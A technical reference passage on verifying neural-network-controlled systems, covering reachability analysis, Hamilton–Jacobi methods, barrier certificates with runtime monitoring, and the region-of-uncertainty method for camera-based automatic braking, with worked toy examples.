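A cell can also be entirely unsafe. With the same speeds and an initial gap of 28 to 30 m, the final gap is between −8.1 and −2 m, so every start leads to a collision and the algorithm refutes the cell. A single simulated collision would show only that the cell contains at least one violation. The certified cells together form an inner approximation of the validity domain, and everything outside the refuted cells forms an outer approximation.

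In most systems the computed reachable set is larger than the true one, because the exact set is too complicated to store. This over-approximation can leave a safe cell undecided, but it never causes an unsafe cell to be certified. Cells along the boundary of the domain therefore need extra splitting. With n axes, each halving of the cell width multiplies the number of cells along the boundary by about 2ⁿ⁻¹.

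*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) applies forward reachability to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, one of 45 small neural networks selects one of five turn commands. The networks take up about 3 MB and replace lookup tables of more than 2 GB. An encounter starts when another aircraft comes within 8,000 ft, and a distance below 500 ft counts as a collision. Between commands, validated simulation integrates the equations of motion with a guaranteed error bound. The resulting enclosure contains the aircraft's motion at every instant, so the analysis cannot miss a collision between two time steps.

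### Passing a set through a neural network

With a neural-network controller, the analysis also has to turn each set of states into a set of commands. A typical network computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to each, such as ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for the rest. Weighted sums of a set are easy to compute, so the error comes from the ReLU. If a neuron's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output is at least 0 and at most 0.75(x + 1). The upper line equals the ReLU at both ends of the interval but is 0.75 too high at x = 0. Replacing every ReLU with such a pair of lines gives an upper and a lower bound on the command, both linear in the state.

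The command then changes the state, which is the input for the next command, so errors can build up. Suppose a controller halves an aircraft's offset from the centreline at every step, and the offset starts between −1 and 1 m. After ten steps the true offset is at most 1 mm. A naive analysis stores the offset and the correction as separate intervals, −1 to 1 m and −0.5 to 0.5 m, which don't record that the correction always points towards the centreline. The analysis therefore includes corrections in the wrong direction, so its interval grows by half at every step and reaches ±58 m after ten.

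Practical tools avoid most of this by storing the command as a function of the state. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which enclose the motion of the physical system using polynomials with an error interval. JuliaReach passes zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides) through the network, and CORA uses a variant that can have curved sides. The fourth tool, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes. Each benchmark specifies a box of initial conditions and a requirement, and a tool can prove the requirement, refute it or fail to decide.

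The table shows the time each tool needed for a proof, with the number of cells where the report gives a uniform split.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor: reach and hold an altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024 cells) | no result listed | not proved |
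| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s (640 cells) | no result listed | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 cells) | 33 s (225 cells) | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking: speed limit that depends on distance | not proved | no result listed | no result listed | not proved |

The two navigation rows differ only in how the controller was trained. The second controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA's proof took 2.3 s instead of 412 s. The training method therefore affects how much of a validity domain an engineer can prove, even when both controllers are safe.

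A tool that fails on the full box may still succeed on a smaller one, which is then an inner approximation of the domain, though it can be very small. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved the requirement when the six initial positions and velocities varied by ±0.004 instead of ±0.4, a box with 10⁻¹² of the original volume. On a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded after each side of the box was shrunk to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. That controller acts every 0.02 s, so the error accumulates over 500 steps in the ten-second benchmark. In the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set grows until it is useless.

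The result also depends on the model's details. On a pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that a controller updating its command every 0.05 s meets the requirement. The version of immrax in the competition models the command as changing continuously, and a simulation of that model from a corner of the box violates the requirement.

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, such as speed and distance. The verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became considerably faster. The competition is good evidence that proofs work for small controllers that receive the state directly, but none of its benchmarks includes a camera.

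### Working backwards from the violation

A forward analysis uses much of its computing time on cells far from any state that violates the requirement. Backward reachability starts with the violating states and computes which earlier states lead to them.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the collision avoidance networks. They first round the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a finite set of values, so they can run the network on every rounded input instead of bounding its output over a set. The algorithm divides the collision states into cells. For each cell, it computes all states one second earlier and keeps those in which a network gives the command that leads to the cell. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where an encounter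 can begin.

A proof obtained this way holds only for the system with rounding. Bak and Tran's proof attempt failed, so they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks. These collisions occur even when the sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and the other aircraft flies straight. The method checks for collisions only once per second, so a proof of safety could miss collisions between checks, but this doesn't affect the collisions they found.

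Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a number for every state instead of a collection of cells. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, so that l is zero or negative exactly when the system has failed. The value function is the smallest l along the run that starts in x at time t and ends at time T:

V(x, t) = min l(x(τ)) over all times τ from t to T

For a requirement such as G(dist > 0), V is the robustness value of the run as a function of its starting state. The validity domain is the set of starting states where V is positive. The remaining states, where V is zero or negative, form the violation set, which the reachability literature calls the backward reachable tube.

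The algorithm does not have to simulate each run to the end. The smallest distance from now on is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next state on, whichever is lower. So it sets V = l at time T and works backwards in small time steps. In continuous time, the same rule becomes a differential equation:

min{∂V/∂t + ∇V · f, l − V} = 0

Here f gives the state's rate of change. The first term is zero while the lowest point still lies ahead, because V then stays constant along the run. The second term is zero when the system is now at its lowest point.

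In the toy model, V = d − v²/8 if T is late enough for every car to stop. The speed changes at −4 m/s² and the gap at −v, so the rate of change of V is (−v/4)(−4) + (1)(−v) = 0. The other term, l − V, equals v²/8 and is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as the equation requires.

No such formula is known for most systems, so the standard method stores V on a grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a grid of simulations.

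### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for TaxiNet

With a camera in the loop, f is unknown because it depends on the steering command, which depends on the picture. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, observe that a grid method needs f only at the grid points. At each point, they render the camera picture in a flight simulator, run the network and record the command. The resulting table from states to commands replaces the camera, network and controller in the calculation.

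Their version of TaxiNet steers a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s by estimating both its offset from the centreline and its heading. The state is the offset, the heading and the position along the runway, with 101 grid values for each. A violation occurs when the aircraft is 10 m or more from the centreline, which puts it off the runway. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates.

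Most of the additional violations that the network caused started near the edges of the runway with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the picture shows little of the runway. The violation set was symmetric about the centreline with true estimates but larger on the right with the network, because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

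The violation set was also unusually large for starts around 110 m along the runway. In a run from one of these states, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft steered off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also did so at night, when the marking was too dark to affect the network. For some starts near the left edge, however, the aircraft stayed on the runway during the day but left it at night because the network could not detect the centreline.

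The patch experiment makes the explanation convincing because it changes only the suspected cause. Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find one failure of this kind. Since the method gives the whole violation set, the engineers could compare day and night and see where each was worse.

The calculation took 6.5 hours, against an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every grid point at 6 s per run. It was faster because it rendered each picture once, whereas separate runs render similar pictures repeatedly. Chakraborty and Bansal put the number of runs at about 10⁵, but the 67.5-day estimate implies about a million, the size of their grid. The comparison also overstates the method's advantage, because a rough map would need far fewer runs. At 6 s each, the 5,000 runs that Part-X was allowed for the three-dimensional F-16 problem would take about 8 hours.

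For a second test they used a wheeled robot that drives through offices using a camera. It has five state variables, so even a coarser grid has 24 million points, and the calculation took 6.5 days. This time they computed a validity domain, the set of states from which the robot reaches its goal without hitting anything, rather than a violation set. The failures outside this domain included collisions with a glass door and with a wall whose colour the network apparently associated with open floor. After they recoloured the wall, the network planned a feasible path.

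Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a second neural network that approximates V. They trained it to satisfy the differential equation at about a million sampled points. This allowed them to add two inputs, the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the clouds (clear or overcast). Clouds made little difference to the violation set, probably because TaxiNet averages neighbouring pixels before processing a picture. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The gain is modest, but the two added inputs have only six combinations, and Chakraborty and colleagues expect the gap to widen with more dimensions.

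Neither version guarantees that the area it marks safe is an inner approximation. The grid points are 1.5 m apart along the runway, and results at those points prove nothing about the pictures between them. A network that approximates V can get the sign wrong anywhere. Both versions do produce a detailed map of likely failures, and an engineer can confirm each failure by simulation.

### Barrier certificates

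A barrier certificate proves safety without computing reachable sets. It is a function B that assigns a number to each state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B along the run is at least −α(B(x)), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

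The third condition limits how fast B can fall while it is positive, and this limit shrinks to zero as B does. A run that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches B < 0, where all the unsafe states are. The states with B ≥ 0 are all safe starting states, and they form an inner approximation.

In the toy model, B = d − v²/8 − 1 is a valid certificate because it is negative whenever the gap is zero or less and stays constant during braking. It certifies every start from which the car stops with at least 1 m to spare. These starts cover 76% of the rectangle of starting points, and the true domain covers 78%. The simpler function B = d − 4.5v − 1 is also valid, because its rate of change is 18 − v, which is positive at every speed up to 17.9 m/s. But it certifies only 36% of the rectangle. A small certified set may therefore reflect a poor choice of B rather than a dangerous system.

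Engineers often train a neural network to serve as B because a suitable formula is hard to guess. A second program, the verifier, then searches for states that break the conditions and adds them to the training data until it finds none. Henzinger and colleagues point out that checking the whole state space also takes computation that grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas a single run is a curve, which takes few points to cover in any dimension.

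### Checking a certificate while the system runs

They therefore propose verifying the certificate only where the system is about to go. At each step, a monitor uses known limits on the controller's commands to compute a region containing every state reachable from the current one within a chosen time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next step. Otherwise, it looks for the boundary B = 0 between the current state and the unsafe state and checks the certificate there. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small pieces of the state space, so for the satellite model they test, each check is a small set of linear inequalities. The monitor moves from piece to piece along the boundary and triggers a fail-safe response if a check fails.

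The proof must account for the monitor's timing. Let ε be the time between observations and h the warning time that the fail-safe response needs. If the monitor checks the next 2ε + h seconds and always finishes within ε, a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the run for at least another h seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 s. A conventional verifier proved a certificate with two layers of eight neurons in 50 s and one with four such layers in 253 s, but it timed out after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average for all three, even with a 20 s lookahead. For the eight-layer certificate, it found violated conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 164 with a 20 s lookahead.

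Each warning means that the certificate failed somewhere in the region the satellite might have entered, so the 164 runs would not necessarily have ended in an unsafe state. This region grows with the prediction horizon, so a longer horizon gives earlier warnings but also more unnecessary ones. The approach tells the engineer whether the next few seconds are covered, but it doesn't identify in advance which starting conditions are safe. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the fail-safe response may come too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

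The monitor still needs a model to predict where the system can go. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* and rely on statistical evidence instead. They consider systems with random disturbances, for which B must be at least 1 outside the safe set and must not rise on average. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the observed change in B and λ is a weight chosen beforehand. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the score does not grow on average, and the probability of an alarm during a run is at most 5%. With λ = 10, a steady rise in B of 0.02 per step multiplies the score by 1.2 per step and triggers the alarm after 17 steps. The 5% bound applies to false alarms, not missed ones. An alarm is evidence that the certificate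 no longer fits the system, but it does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

### Why these proofs stop at the camera

All the proofs above rely on bounds that hold for every state in a set. For a cell of aircraft positions, such a bound would require a set containing every picture the camera could take from the cell, but no one has an exact model of how a scene becomes an image. The set of all possible pixel arrays would be a valid bound, but as Chakraborty and Bansal note, most such arrays are not pictures of anything. Some would make the network steer the wrong way, so the analysis would certify almost nothing.

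A renderer doesn't solve the problem, because it produces one image per state and doesn't limit how much the image can change from one state to the next. For example, the runway marking changed the steering command only from certain positions, which a coarser grid could have missed.

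## Where the learned component's errors can matter: the region of uncertainty

Dreossi and colleagues first analyse the system without camera pictures. They replace the image classifier with two stand-ins, one always right and one always wrong, and compute a validity domain for each. If an environment behaviour is safe with the first stand-in but not with the second, the classifier's errors can make the system unsafe. These behaviours form the region of uncertainty, and Dreossi and colleagues examine pictures only for this region.

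### Two validity domains and a subtraction

The first six lines of their Algorithm 1 compute the region for a model M with a learned component and an STL formula φ:

1. Build the optimistic abstraction M⁺, a version of M in which the learned component labels every input correctly. (An abstraction is a simplified model that takes the place of a more detailed one.)
2. Build the pessimistic abstraction M⁻, in which the component labels every input wrongly.
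3. Compute the validity domain of φ for M⁺, written U⁺_φ, and for M⁻, written U⁻_φ.
4. Subtract the second from the first: U_rou = U⁺_φ ∖ U⁻_φ.

Neither abstraction needs images, because the simulation contains the obstacle's true position. That position determines the correct label and, since there are only two labels, the wrong one too. For the braking system, the outcome then depends only on the starting speed and gap, and Breach can sample these as it would the inputs of any other simulator. A search of M itself would also have to cover the image in every frame.

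The analysis returns to the pictures later, but only for starts in the region of uncertainty. Each start still has far too many pictures to check them all. The subtraction removes the starts for which searching the pictures would waste time. An engineer can also skip M⁻ and search the pictures for all of U⁺_φ, which saves one analysis but makes the search larger.

"Always wrong" has a single meaning only for a classifier with two labels. TaxiNet estimates a distance, which can be wrong by a centimetre or ten metres, to either side. To build M⁻ for TaxiNet, an engineer would have to pick one of these errors, and the region of uncertainty would depend on the choice.

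### The four parts of the map

In the toy model, M⁺ is the car with perfect perception, which brakes immediately and is safe if v²/8 < d. In M⁻ the camera never detects the obstacle, so only the radar triggers braking and the car has min(d, 30) metres in which to stop:

U⁻_φ = {(v, d) : v²/8 < min(d, 30)}

For gaps of up to 30 m the two domains are the same, so the subtraction leaves nothing. For larger gaps it leaves the cars that can stop within d but not within 30 m:

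U_rou = {(v, d) : 30 ≤ v²/8 < d}

The region starts at √240 = 15.5 m/s. Above this speed no start is safe without the camera. The two abstractions divide the rectangle of starting points as follows:

| With M⁺ | With M⁻ | Share of the area | Example | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 72% | 12 m/s, 50 m | The car stops whatever the camera detects |
| safe | collision | 5.6% | 17 m/s, 50 m | The camera decides the outcome |
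| collision | collision | 22% | 16 m/s, 28 m | The car crashes whatever the camera detects |
| collision | safe | 0% | none | Perfect perception would cause the crash |

Retraining the network can make the car safer only in the region of uncertainty, so the search for misclassified pictures should focus there. Where both abstractions lead to a collision, a better network would not help, and the engineer has to improve the brakes or the controller, or lower the speed limit. Where both are safe, retraining would not make the car any safer.

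The last row is empty in the toy model because braking earlier never makes the outcome worse. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) restates the method and says only that "it is expected that" U⁺_φ contains U⁻_φ. It gives no proof, and the containment does not hold for some systems.

The region also depends on the formula. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* uses a minimum distance of 2 m as its example requirement for the braking system. With this requirement, the region in the toy model starts at a lower speed, 15.0 m/s, and its share of the area increases from 5.6% to 6.6%.

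### An error budget for each start

Inside the region, the outcome depends on how long the camera misses the obstacle. A car at 17 m/s needs 36.1 m to stop. If it starts 50 m from the obstacle, it has 13.9 m to spare, which it covers in 0.82 s. If the camera detects the obstacle within that time, the car stops before reaching it. If the camera never detects it, the radar triggers braking at 30 m and the car hits the obstacle at 7 m/s.

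In general, the camera can miss the obstacle for less than (d − v²/8)/v seconds. This limit turns the region into an error budget. The following table also gives the budget as a number of pictures, assuming that the camera takes 30 pictures per second, with the first at the start.

| Start | Road needed (m) | Road to spare (m) | Time to spare (s) | Pictures the camera can miss in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
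| 16 m/s, 33 m | 32.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 17 m/s, 40 m | 36.1 | 3.9 | 0.23 | 6 |
| 17 m/s, 50 m | 36.1 | 13.9 | 0.82 | 24 |
| 17.9 m/s, 60 m | 40.1 | 19.9 | 1.11 | 33 |
| 16 m/s, 60 m | 32.0 | 28.0 | 1.75 | 52 |

Starting conditions in the region differ widely in how well the network must perform. At 16 m/s and 33 m, the second missed picture causes a crash, while at the same speed and 60 m, the camera has well over a second to recover.

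A network's error rate doesn't determine how likely it is to exceed this budget. From 17 m/s and 50 m, a crash requires 25 misses in a row. If the network misses the vehicle in half of all pictures, each independently of the others, the probability of 25 misses is 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. If it instead always detects half of all vehicles and never detects the other half, perhaps because of their colour or position, the error rate is still 50%, but the probability of a crash rises to 50%. Successive pictures of one approach look much alike, so real networks are probably closer to the second case. An engineer therefore needs to know in which kinds of scene the network misses vehicles, and an average error rate over a set of photographs does not show this.

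The budget is this simple only because a single detection makes the toy car brake until it stops. If the controller released the brakes whenever the detection disappeared, the outcome would depend on the timing of the misses as well as their number.

### The regions of the Simulink braking model

Dreossi and colleagues computed the region for their braking system, which they modelled in Simulink, a graphical tool for simulating control systems. The starting speeds and gaps cover the same ranges as in the toy model. They assume that the radars measure every distance within their range exactly. If they did not, any radar error would appear in both abstractions, and we could not attribute it to the network by subtracting one from the other.

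The optimistic map is computed with a classifier that always detects the vehicle ahead, and the pessimistic map with one that always misses it. The controller uses the classifier only beyond 30 m, so the comparison can be restricted to starts at 30 m or more. In that range, the boundary of the pessimistic domain is a vertical line on the map, which means that whether a start is safe depends only on its speed. The toy model has the same kind of line at 15.5 m/s, because a car that ignores the obstacle until 30 m reaches that point at its starting speed, however far away it began. The region of uncertainty contains the starts that are faster than the pessimistic boundary allows but still safe with perfect detection.

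The region extends to much lower speeds than the toy model's. Dreossi and colleagues pick one candidate start from it with a speed of 24 mph and a gap of 35 m, whereas the toy region starts at 34.7 mph. A car at 24 mph can stop within 30 m by slowing at only 1.9 m/s², less than half the toy car's deceleration. The Simulink car apparently brakes later or more gently, which is plausible because its controller passes through a warning mode before it brakes. Most of the difference between the two regions therefore comes from the controller, although the region is supposed to show where the network's errors can matter. An engineer could shrink the region by making the car brake harder once the radar detects something.

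Dreossi and colleagues also tested an error outside the region of uncertainty. Inception-v3, another image classifier, missed a car in a picture that corresponds to a gap of 4.88 m. At that gap, initial speeds between 4 and 40 mph lead to a collision with or without the error, because the controller doesn't use the classifier at such short range. It is odd that a car collides at 4 mph, since it could stop within 4.88 m by slowing at 0.33 m/s², which any working brake can do. This suggests a weakness in the controller or an artefact of the model, which improving the classifier would not remove.

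### Why "always wrong" may not be the worst case

The subtraction relies on U⁻_φ being the set of starting states that are safe whatever the network outputs. But M⁻ covers only the case where every answer is wrong. A controller with memory may handle that case well and still fail when right and wrong answers alternate.

The following controller, constructed for this reference, does so. It is the toy controller with one extra rule. If the camera detects an obstacle beyond 30 m and then loses it while the obstacle is still beyond 30 m, the controller treats the detection as a false alarm, releases the brakes and ignores the radar for the next two seconds. The rule is sensible because it keeps the car from braking hard for a reflection that both sensors pick up.

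The extra rule has no effect in either abstraction, because the camera never loses the obstacle in M⁺ and never detects it in M⁻. Both validity domains and the region of uncertainty are therefore unchanged.

A car that starts at 12 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, needs 18 m to stop. It stops with 32 m to spare with M⁺ and 12 m to spare with M⁻, so this start lies outside the region of uncertainty. Suppose the camera misses the obstacle at first, detects it in a single picture at a gap of 31 m, and misses it again in the next. The one correct detection causes a crash, because it makes the controller ignore the radar for two seconds, in which the car covers about 24 m. The car then has 7 m left and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

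In the worst case, the camera loses the obstacle just before the gap reaches 30 m. The car then has 30 − 2v metres left when the controller uses the radar again, so if the starting gap is above 30 m, only starting speeds below about 9.4 m/s are safe for every pattern of network outputs. The network's outputs can decide the outcome in 22.5% of the starting rectangle, but the subtraction gives 5.6%. An engineer who relied on the subtraction would not look at the pictures for the other 17% of the rectangle.

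Perception systems do switch back and forth between answers. In March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its official report on the accident, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system alternated for about five seconds between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it treated her as moving in the same direction as the car, in the neighbouring lane. The board found that the system failed to predict that her path would cross the car's (Fortune, 2019). A constant wrong label might have led to the same crash, so the accident doesn't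 prove that alternation was worse. But neither M⁺ nor M⁻ contains a run in which the answers alternate, so comparing the two would not have tested the effect of alternation.

### Letting the component answer arbitrarily

The repair proposed here is to let the component give any answer at each step. For the braking system, a run then depends on the start and on a sequence of answers, each "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Two sets replace the two validity domains:

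- U_all contains the starts that are safe for every sequence of answers.
- U_some contains the starts that are safe for at least one sequence.

The repaired region of uncertainty is U_some ∖ U_all. Whatever pictures the camera takes, the real network produces one of these sequences. A start in U_all is therefore safe with the real network, and a start outside U_some leads to a violation with any network. For the real system's validity domain U_φ, this means

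U_all ⊆ U_φ ⊆ U_some

so U_all is an inner approximation and U_some an outer one. U⁻_φ and U⁺_φ come with no such guarantee.

They do have it if changing a single answer from wrong to right never turns a safe run into a violation. Suppose a start is safe when all answers are wrong. Correcting answers one at a time can produce any other sequence, and the run stays safe after each correction, so the start belongs to U_all. If a start is safe for some sequence, correcting the errors in that sequence makes every answer right and keeps the run safe, so the start belongs to U⁺_φ. Therefore, U⁻_φ = U_all and U⁺_φ = U_some. The original toy controller meets the condition because an earlier detection only makes the car brake earlier. The controller with the false-alarm rule doesn't, because a single correct answer can disable its radar.

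Simulating every sequence is out of the question, because four seconds at 30 pictures per second allow 2¹²⁰ of them. The backward calculation used in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this. Let l(x) again be the signed distance from state x to the failure set, and let f(x, a) be the next state if the component gives answer a. The value for U_all at step k is

V_k(x) = min{ l(x), min_a V_{k+1}(f(x, a)) }

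where min_a takes the lower of the values for the two answers. For U_some, the higher value replaces it. Each set then takes 240 evaluations per state for the 120 steps. The state must include the controller's memory, such as the time left until it uses the radar again, and every such variable adds a dimension to the grid.

Published methods use the same idea in other forms. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath replace neural-network perception with "probabilistic or worst-case" abstractions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions earlier models with non-deterministic transitions, where a state can have several successors and the analysis has to consider all of them.

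Assuming arbitrary answers can also be far too pessimistic. If TaxiNet could report any offset, it could report throughout a run that the aircraft was far to the left of the centreline, and the controller would steer it off the right side of the runway. Almost no starting state would be safe for every sequence of answers, so the region would cover nearly the whole map and would not help anyone decide where to look. To be useful, the region needs a limit on the errors or information about how often they occur. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* uses information about frequency. It replaces the camera and the network with a probabilistic component that maps the true state to an estimate, and computes this component separately from the rest of the system. This analysis can distinguish a frequent error from one that is merely possible, but its result is only as accurate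 as the probabilities in the component.

### Errors that prevent a violation

An error can also turn a violation into a safe run. This happens even with the original toy controller if the obstacle appears late. In another of this reference's own examples, a car drives at 16 m/s towards a crossing 44 m ahead. The road is empty for the first second, and then a pedestrian steps out.

With perfect perception, the car drives 16 m before the pedestrian appears 28 m ahead. It brakes immediately but needs 32 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 5.7 m/s. If the camera mistakes a shadow for a vehicle at the start, the car brakes one second earlier and stops 12 m before the crossing. A classifier that is always wrong has the same effect, because it reports a vehicle on the empty road. The behaviour therefore belongs to U⁻_φ but not to U⁺_φ, contrary to the expectation in *Semantic Adversarial Deep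 Learning*.

A missed detection can also prevent a crash. A cruder version of the Simulink model's warning mode might warn the driver when the camera detects an obstacle, then wait two seconds before braking, even if the obstacle comes within radar range during the wait. If the car is travelling at 14 m/s toward an obstacle 40 m away and the driver does not react, a correct detection leaves 12 m for braking when the car needs 24.5 m, so it crashes at 10 m/s. If the camera misses the obstacle, the controller gives no warning and the radar triggers braking at 30 m, so the car stops with 5.5 m to spare.

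Algorithm 1 returns the starts that violate φ in M⁺ without running M on them. Both examples show that such a start may be safe in the real system, so an engineer has to simulate M there before reporting a violation. For the same reason, we can't say in general that the car crashes from these starts whatever the network does, although this is true in the toy model. The repaired region includes both examples because each is safe for some of the network's answers and unsafe for others.

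Even so, a starting state from which the system fails with perfect perception deserves attention. If a car avoids a pedestrian only because a shadow triggers a false alarm, retraining the network to remove that false alarm would make the car less safe.

### What a proof would require

Dreossi and colleagues use the region of uncertainty to find violations. For systems that include black-box parts, they write that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness", and their procedure ends when it finds a violation or runs out of resources. They say the same framework could prove safety if it had both a verifier that can prove safety properties of M⁺ and M⁻ and a systematic refinement strategy that covers the region.

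The first condition rules out domains computed by sampling, and an error in U⁻_φ would be especially harmful. If a sampled map wrongly includes a cell in U⁻_φ, the subtraction removes that cell from the region and no one examines its pictures. Wrongly leaving out a safe cell only leads to an unnecessary search. A proof therefore needs an inner approximation of U⁻_φ, which the reachability tools can provide for small systems with known equations. In M⁻ this analysis doesn't need to include the camera, since the state determines the wrong label.

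These two conditions are not sufficient, because the proof also requires that every start in U⁻_φ be safe with the real network. With the false-alarm rule, the car could still crash from 12 m/s and 50 m, which is outside the region, even if a verifier computed both domains exactly and a refinement strategy covered the entire region. An engineer can meet the requirement by showing that a correct answer never does harm, or by using U_all instead.

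The refinement strategy is the hardest part because it has to deal with images. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* describes a loop in which a component-level analysis looks for misclassified inputs in the region and a system-level verifier checks whether they lead to a violation. If the analysis finds no errors and the verifier can prove that no counterexample exists, the loop may report that the specification holds. If an error turns out to be harmless, the loop updates the region and runs another round. The conclusion that the specification holds depends entirely on the verifier's proof, since a search by sampling can miss errors that exist.

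Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, consider the falsification method very useful for debugging but find it unclear how it could provide guarantees. Their alternative is assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits a proof in two. The first part shows that the rest of the system meets the requirement if the network satisfies an assumption, and the second shows that the network satisfies it. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The first part would show that the brakes and vehicle stop the car within three seconds if the label is "red", and the second would show that the network labels a red light "red".

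To verify the network, Păsăreanu and colleagues group training inputs with the same label into clusters and use a solver to check that every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre gets that label. They tried this on the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, using about 2.7 million labelled inputs. The solver proved 125 clusters completely safe and excluded particular wrong labels for another 52. But an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, whereas a picture has 1.8 million. A small shift of the camera changes most pixels near the edges of objects, so covering every view from even one start in the region could take an enormous number of clusters. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only inside the clusters proved safe, and they suggest a runtime guard for all other inputs.

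The error budget makes the network's task somewhat easier. Starting at 17 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the toy camera only has to detect the obstacle once before the gap falls to 36.1 m, so proving that it detects the obstacle in a few of the 25 views in that interval would be enough.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives a procedure for computing the whole map. It divides the starting states into cells, looks for failures by simulation, and then tries to prove the remaining cells safe by reachability analysis, splitting them where necessary. If a simulation finds a failure in a cell, the procedure marks the whole cell unsafe, so the verified cells remain an inner approximation of the safe set. The procedure replaces the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that generates observations from the state and from extra inputs called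 latents. The analysis bounds the observations for every latent in a given set. This resembles the repair above, except that the network's input can vary only as far as the surrogate allows, which avoids most of the excessive pessimism.

A proof of this kind applies to the surrogate. It extends to the real camera only if the surrogate can produce every observation that matters, and the reachability analysis can't establish that it can. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) has the same limitation. It searches for an abstraction of the camera and network that makes the closed loop safe, but how perception depends on the environment is only partly understood, so any claim that the abstraction is close to the real system has to rest on measurements.

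## Finding real errors inside the region of uncertainty

The region of uncertainty contains the starting states from which a classifier's errors could cause a crash. Whether a particular network makes those errors depends on the pictures it receives. Dreossi and colleagues use a program they call the machine-learning analyser to look for pictures that cause errors. It tests the network on generated scenes and estimates where else the network fails. They then run the whole braking model to check whether a failure leads to a collision.

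### Scenes described by three numbers

The analyser uses only pictures that differ from a realistic scene in meaningful ways. In the main example, the scene is a two-lane desert highway with one car on it, and three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each version:

- the car's lateral position, from left (0) to right (1)
- its distance from the camera, from near (0) to far (1)
- the brightness of the picture, from dark (0) to bright (1).

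Together, the three axes form the semantic feature space A = [0,1]³. The concretisation function γ turns a point in A into a picture, so γ(0, 0, 0) shows a nearby car on the left in dim light, and γ(1, 1, 1) a distant car on the right in bright light. The abstraction function α maps a picture back to its point in A, but is defined only for pictures of this road with this car. Since γ puts the car into every picture, the correct label is always "car", and nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

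The distance axis links the pictures to the braking model. Dreossi and colleagues map a gap of 40 m to 0.2 and one of 56 m to 0.28, so the axis covers 200 m. The camera matters at gaps of 30 to 60 m, which correspond to 0.15 to 0.30 on the axis. The researchers defined this mapping by hand, but a simulator that renders each picture from the car's position would provide it automatically.

### Approximating the network by interpolation

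Classifying one picture is fast, but even three axes contain infinitely many scenes. The analyser fills the gaps with a simpler function, written f̃, that predicts the network's label from the three numbers:

1. Choose points in A, spread evenly by a Halton or lattice sequence.
2. Turn each point into a picture with γ and record the network's label.
3. Interpolate between the recorded labels to obtain f̃.
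4. Choose new points and compare f̃ with the network's actual labels there.
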